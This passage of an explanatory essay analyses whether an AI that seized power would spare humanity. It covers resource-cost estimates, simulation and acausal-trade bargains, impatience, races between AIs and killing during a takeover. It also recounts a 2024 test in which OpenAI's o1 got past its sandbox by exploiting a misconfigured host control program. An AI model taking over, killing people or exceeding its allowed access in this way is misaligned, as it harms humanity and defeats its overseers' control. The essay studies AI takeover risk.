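| Letting sunlight through: moving gap, or empty band | 0.02 seconds to 10 minutes, or 30 minutes to 4 days | 1 in 10¹⁹ to 1 in 3 × 10¹⁴, or 1 in 10¹⁴ to 1 in 500 billion |
| Shading Earth from the swarm's heat | under 30 minutes | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| Moving everyone to habitats | 18 days | 1 in 110 billion |
| Running everyone as uploads | 11 minutes, plus scanning | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁴, plus scanning |

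Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ranks the options in the same order in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates less than a billionth for preserving Earth and perhaps a trillionth for uploads. The upload figure would allow about two days of scanning.

Nearly all the uncertainty in how much a superintelligence would lose by keeping Earth alive comes from the cap on industry. Slow growth would increase the loss, but not drastically. If industry doubled only every 50 years, the longest delay would be 450 years, and the loss would be one part in 12 million.

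Impatience could increase these losses far more. If an optimizer valued results one part in 5.5 million less for each year they came late, each year of delay would lose it a thousand times as much as the table shows. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, it would lose 55 million times as much. A rival in the same solar system could have a similar effect, because a lead of a few days might decide which of them got nearly everything.

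These estimates also assume that the optimizer can reach other galaxies. If it had to stay in the solar system, it would lose at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its power to a moving gap for as long as the Sun shone, about 4 billion times the table's lowest figure for such a gap. If factories never worked in space, the cap on Earth would be permanent, and the optimizer would give up 99.8 percent of the industry it could ever have.

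## Whether an AI would pay a very small price

Most people in this debate agree that a superintelligence could keep everyone alive by giving up a tiny share of what it could eventually own, but they disagree about whether an AI that had seized power against people's wishes would do so.

### Why a low price might not be enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies to people who think an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the AI to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault could easily send $77 to a stranger who asked for it, but he won't unless he wants to. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, the stranger probably wouldn't get any, because Arnault could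 pay for only about 2.2 billion things and would have far more than that to choose from.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would take almost no effort, but you almost certainly don't do it. The 800 gigawatts that people's bodies run on would be a tiny fraction of a Dyson swarm's output, but an AI would still use that power for something else unless it preferred keeping people alive to every other use.

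Arnault is only declining to give a gift, though, while an AI that took all the sunlight would be killing people for the equivalent of $77. Most people who would never send a stranger $77 wouldn't kill one for it, because they think killing is much worse than not giving. An AI might not think so, so the answer still depends on what it cares about.

Ricardo's law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could buy their sunlight instead. Under this basic result in economics, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for some of Sylvania's hot dogs, the times fall to 25 and 45 hours. But the law applies only if both countries continue to exist, and it doesn't guarantee that workers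 produce enough to cover their own upkeep. For example, after cars arrived, many horses' work was worth less than their upkeep.

By a rough estimate, people wouldn't be useful enough to the AI to justify the sunlight needed to feed them. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If crops turn 1 percent of sunlight into food, growing that food takes 10,000 watts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would turn the same sunlight into about 3,300 watts of usable power, enough to run about 80 simulated human minds at 40 watts each, a figure derived from Bostrom's estimates. A person would have to be more useful to the AI than those 80 minds to justify using that sunlight for food.

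Soares adds that an indifferent AI would gain something by using up Earth, because speeding up its first steps would bring more galaxies within reach. After ten doublings, for example, its industry could run for about 12 days on the energy from burning the biosphere. If that let the AI launch its probes 12 days sooner, it would gain about a tenth of a galaxy on average, or 6 billion stars. That is a negligible share of what it could reach but far more than Earth, so an AI that gave people no weight at all would have no reason to turn it down.

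All this assumes that the AI can always use more energy. Yudkowsky expects this, partly because companies train their models to keep trying when a problem is hard. He describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into software that had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control program on the host machine, and used it to start a fresh copy of the software with a command that printed the answer. He also argues that an AI with a hundred wants would have reason to enclose the Sun if just one of them had no limit.

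The test is good evidence of persistence but poor evidence of unlimited wants, since the task only required getting the answer. The argument from mixed wants is stronger, but it also supports the other side, because an AI with a hundred different wants might also want people to survive.

### How a slight concern could be enough

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. But in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he argues that complete indifference is unlikely. He expects keeping people alive to delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources through this delay, so even a very weak preference for human survival might be enough for it to spare people.

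A month should be enough to build habitats, but preserving Earth itself would probably take longer. In the comments under his post, Greenblatt estimates that leaving Earth undamaged could take up to three years, though he thinks it would probably take less than one. An AI with only a slight concern for people might therefore save them without saving their planet. Greenblatt suggests it might boil the oceans while keeping people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as uploads.

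Human behaviour gives some support to the idea that weak concern can be enough to motivate a very small sacrifice. Christiano has pointed out that a trillionth of the world's income is only about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on many things they care little about, such as preserving the environment.

Soares doubts that people would benefit much if an AI cared slightly about something to do with humans. He expects that the AI could satisfy this concern better by building something else than by keeping the present humans alive. A reader of Greenblatt's post made a related objection, that respect for the wishes of existing beings is a very specific value, and that if AIs were likely to acquire it by default, making them safe would be a mostly solved problem.

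Greenblatt replied that humans have some of this respect, however narrow the target is. Humans are only one example, and evolution shaped them very differently from how companies train AIs. But AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so the example is probably more relevant to them than it would be to aliens. The objection is still a good reason not to count on AIs having this respect.

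Greenblatt gives rough probabilities, all of which assume that AIs have already taken over. He puts the chance that they have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, counting both their own preferences and payment from somebody else. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, and lowers this to 15 percent because some AIs might care much more than slightly. The chance that most people survive the industrial growth is then

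0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

Some AIs might also not want to grow quickly, which improves humanity's odds a little. In the end, he estimates about a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

The 85 percent depends heavily on payment. In a later comment, Greenblatt gives a 35 percent chance that AIs care enough by themselves to spend one part in 10 billion of their resources on people. That would pay for a delay of six and a half months, which is plenty for habitats but might not be enough to preserve Earth. He gives a 75 percent chance that trade would provide a sufficient reason, provided that the AIs take such trades seriously and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

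1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84

He accepts that they are partly linked, which would lower this figure. If trade didn't work at all, the same method would give about a 70 percent chance that industrial growth kills most people. Greenblatt also became more pessimistic after writing the post. In the later comment, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity at about 35 percent, and the chance of an outcome close to extinction at about 25 percent.

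### A share of everything, or the value of a galaxy

One of Greenblatt's readers argued that caring slightly about something is different from giving it a slight share of your resources. If preserving Earth meant giving up one galaxy, that might be only a billionth of the AI's resources, but the AI could still do a great deal with it. The reader compared this to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples.

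Whether the AI thinks in galaxies or in shares makes an enormous difference. Let s be the share of the reachable universe that the AI loses by sparing people, and N the number of stars it could reach. If it values everything in proportion to its size, it spares people only when their survival is worth more to it than

s × N

stars. If it sets aside a fixed share w of its resources for people, it spares them whenever w is larger than s, and N drops out.

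The table gives the price both ways, using Ord's lower figure of 10²¹ stars.

| Delay | Share lost | Stars lost | Stars lost for each person alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes (running everyone as uploads) | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 million | 1 for every 2,500 people |
| 18 days (moving everyone to habitats) | 1 in 110 billion | 9 billion | 1 |
| 1 month | 1 in 66 billion | 15 billion | 2 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 180 billion | 23 |
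| 9 years (the longest delay from limiting industry) | 1 in 610 million | 1.6 trillion | 200 |

So an AI that counted stars would move people to habitats only if it valued each person more than a star and everything it could build with one. A bigger universe would make this less likely, because the AI would lose more stars by doing so. With Ord's upper figure of 10²³ stars, it would lose about 100 per person. The size of the universe would make no difference to an AI that cared about the fraction of stars it lost rather than the number.

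Another reader reached a similar conclusion by considering computing power. If keeping a person comfortable takes 8 tonnes of matter, and a kilogram of ideal computer can perform 10³⁵ operations a second, then that matter could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations for each second the person lives. The reader estimates that all the computers in the world would need 3 billion years to do that many. But 8 tonnes is only about one part in 10⁴⁷ of the mass of the reachable stars.

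Greenblatt replied that the kind of caring he had in mind would lead an AI to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for people, even after it learned how much it could do with that fraction. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't do this, because it would have no reason to favour people who happened to be using some of the matter already. But he thought AIs might also care about how they treat beings that already exist. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

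A critic in the same discussion called this "human-like scope insensitivity", the human tendency to react to large numbers as if they were small, and thought an advanced AI would be unlikely to share it because it would interfere with other abilities. That seems too quick, because someone can understand how large a galaxy is and still refuse to kill for it, just as someone can keep a promise after learning that breaking it would benefit them greatly. It is harder to say whether training would produce an AI with a limit like that, and neither side has much evidence.

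Even an AI that gave each of its concerns a share of its resources might have too many concerns to give people much. If it had a trillion weak concerns and treated them all equally, people would get at most a trillionth of its resources, which might be enough to run uploads but not to build habitats.

The reader with the peaches also thought that a weak preference might not last through a long plan. Suppose that at each step, the AI had a one in ten chance of choosing Earth over its main goal. It would spare Earth one time in ten if that took a single decision, but only once in 10 billion tries if it took ten. This would be a problem for an AI that kept reconsidering, but not for one that could make a decision and stick to it.

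### Payment through trade or simulation

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if somebody else made it worthwhile. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes how this might work. Suppose a civilization like ours builds a superintelligence that does what its makers want, then settles much of the universe. The civilization could run realistic simulations of worlds where an AI has just taken over, and give ten real planets to any AI that spared the people in its simulation.

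An AI that took over our world wouldn't know whether it was in one of these simulations. By sparing Earth, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it wasn't. If p is the chance that it is in a simulation, sparing Earth pays when

10p > 1 − p

or when p is above 1 in 11. Philosophers call this kind of bargain acausal trade, because the two sides never communicate or affect each other directly.

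Matolcsi recognizes that the true price is probably the delay, not the planet, and that the payment would have to be larger to cover it. A simple model shows how much larger. Suppose that people keep control in a fraction q of all the worlds like ours. To make up for a loss of share s in the other worlds, they have to pay a share b of their own resources, where

b × q = s × (1 − q)

If q is 10 percent and the delay is a year, b is about one part in 610 million, which the survivors could easily give up. But if q were as low as one in 5.5 billion, roughly the chance of 32 coin flips all landing heads, they would have to give up everything they owned.

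Soares replied in the comments that humanity's chance of survival could be far lower than it looks. He used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches. Someone might put humanity's chances at 50 percent only because they don't know how hard the problem is, while nearly all the branches that start from today end the same way. If survival took 75 lucky coin flips, he calculated, the survivors couldn't get the losers a single star. A year's delay loses about 180 billion stars, so the real limit is 32 flips.

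People in branches that split off long ago might have had better luck, but Soares thinks they would have so many lost worlds to rescue that they could spare little for ours. Other AIs could also outbid them. For instance, an AI that wanted staples might offer to make paperclips in its own world if the AI here made staples. He thinks it is more likely that aliens in our own universe would buy stored copies of people's brains, but he doesn't think this would justify telling people they will survive.

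Matolcsi answered that history isn't so predictable, since an illness or the death of an important person could change the outcome. He added that if 75 coin flips couldn't change it, nobody's work on AI safety could make enough difference to be worth doing. Soares agreed that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, but his best guess was that saving humanity starting today would take more.

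The bargain has other weak points. Survivors would have to deliver the reward after the danger had passed, and several readers doubted that a promise made today could bind them. The AI would also have to give up resources for a reward it might never receive. Greenblatt's 75 percent seems high for an argument with so many steps. By his method, halving that figure would lower the chance that most people survive industrial growth from about 72 percent to about 50 percent.

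### An impatient AI

The price is low only for an AI that cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present. Suppose that it values a result less the later it comes, at a rate r per year. A delay of d years then costs it a share

1 − e^(−rd)

of everything it values. At 1 percent a year, a year's delay costs 1 percent, and moving everyone to habitats costs one part in 2,000.

An AI like this would hardly care about other galaxies. Even if its resources grew like a sphere expanding at the speed of light, 99 percent of what it valued would come in the first 1,000 years, and the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. Earth would also be a much larger share of what it valued.

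Even a far less impatient AI could cause trouble. Greenblatt is concerned about AIs that would lose much more than one part in a million of the value they expect if they waited a month. A discount rate of about one part in 80,000 a year would produce a monthly loss of about one part in a million. At this rate, results lose half their value only after 58,000 years, so an AI could be far more patient than any business or government and still consider the loss from a month's delay significant.

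Danger, like impatience, makes delay worse for an AI. If waiting a year added a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, to a rival or an accident, the expected loss would be about 5,500 times the value of the lost galaxies. A cautious AI might therefore hurry even if it was perfectly patient. How much this matters depends on whether sparing people would delay the AI's defences as well as its growth, and an AI firmly in control could probably build its defences first.

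Greenblatt thinks most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would gain less from a plan that took years, and it would be more willing to accept a deal from people. This is reassuring about very impatient AIs. But to an AI that discounted the future by 1 percent a year, a five-year takeover would be worth only about 5 percent less than an immediate one, so it would still have nearly as much reason to try.

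### AIs racing each other

Competition could raise the price even more. If two AIs' industries are both growing at a rate g, and one of them pauses for a time d to protect people, its size relative to its rival falls by a factor of

e^(−gd)

When industry doubles every year, g is 0.69, and pausing for a year leaves the AI half as large, relative to its rival, as it would have been without the pause. The next table compares this loss with the loss for an AI that has no rivals.

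| Delay | Loss to a patient AI with no rivals | Loss at a discount rate of 1 percent a year | Fall in size relative to a rival, doubling every year | The same, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 2 trillion | 0.003 percent | 0.2 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 month | 1 in 66 billion | 0.08 percent | 6 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 percent | 50 percent | 99.98 percent |
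| 9 years | 1 in 610 million | 9 percent | 99.8 percent | nearly everything |

Suppose the two AIs start out equal and eventually divide the solar system in proportion to their size. If each doubles in size every year, an AI that paused for a month would end up with 48.6 percent instead of half, and one that paused for a year would get a third. If the larger AI could defeat the smaller one, an AI that paused even briefly might lose everything. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would care far too little to pause.

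The AIs would compete hardest while they were still building industry around the Sun. Once one of them controlled most of the Sun's power, or they had settled on borders, a year's delay would again matter little compared with the billions of years ahead. But the growth that threatens people on Earth comes early, when the AIs would have the most to lose by slowing down.

An agreement could remove most of the problem. If both AIs paused for a year, they would still be equal, and each would lose only one part in 5.5 billion of its future. But each would be tempted to cheat, because with yearly doubling, an AI that kept going while the other paused would end up with two-thirds of the solar system. Superintelligent AIs might be very good at checking that their rivals kept the agreement. Greenblatt counts a race as a reason for people to die only if the AIs can't coordinate and any AI that protected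 people would lose a substantial share.

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, competition between AIs is less likely to kill people, but their survival then depends on that single AI's goals.

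### When the price isn't the reason

An AI might kill people for reasons that have little to do with the resources needed to keep them alive. Greenblatt gives separate estimates for three causes of death, again assuming AIs have taken over.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die | 15 percent |
| The takeover itself | 25 percent of people on average, if industrial growth doesn't kill everyone | 5 percent |
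| An AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8 percent chance that many people die | 4 percent |

Together these give about a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so on average a takeover would kill about half of everyone alive.

Killing people could help an AI take over or stay in control afterwards, because people might launch missiles, sabotage its machines or build a competing AI. Success is worth so much to the AI that even a tiny increase in its chance of success would outweigh a slight concern for people. If the AI valued their survival at a billionth of everything it could gain, it would kill them all whenever doing so raised its chance of success by more than one in a billion.

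Greenblatt doesn't think mass killing would always help. Human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and an AI that gained power gradually might do better to avoid provoking people. Some readers objected that coup leaders spare people because they want somebody to rule and trade with, while an AI with its own robots wouldn't need people for either. This is a real difference, but until the AI had enough robots, it would still need people, and attacking them would be risky.

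In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects many more deaths after a takeover, about 89 percent of people on average. He argues that people would fight back rather than let an AI's factories boil the oceans, and that either they would stop the AI early or it would wipe them out to end the threat. He therefore thinks it unlikely that about half of humanity would die. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

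The point about resistance is good, though the comparison with aircraft is loose. Calculations of how few resources an AI would need to shelter people generally assume that it is already in complete control and that people cooperate. An AI far stronger than humanity might be able to stop people from fighting without killing them, but a weaker one would have more trouble.

An AI could also have plans for people or for Earth. Humans feature heavily in its training, so it might come to want something specific from them that they would hate. Plans for Earth itself would be less dangerous, because the AI could move people elsewhere first. If it cared about other animals as much as humans, saving them all could take far more resources, since whales and chimpanzees would need room too.

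Some AIs might intend to save people but never do it. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations are bad at tasks that take very few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might handle such tasks better, and that such neglect is possible but unlikely.

Timing also matters, because the first AI to take over might be much weaker than a mature superintelligence and have all its resources on one planet. A mature superintelligence expanding to billions of galaxies could spare Earth using almost none of its resources. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would have more trouble securing victory without doing so. An AI might therefore kill people before it had enough resources for their survival to require only a negligible share.
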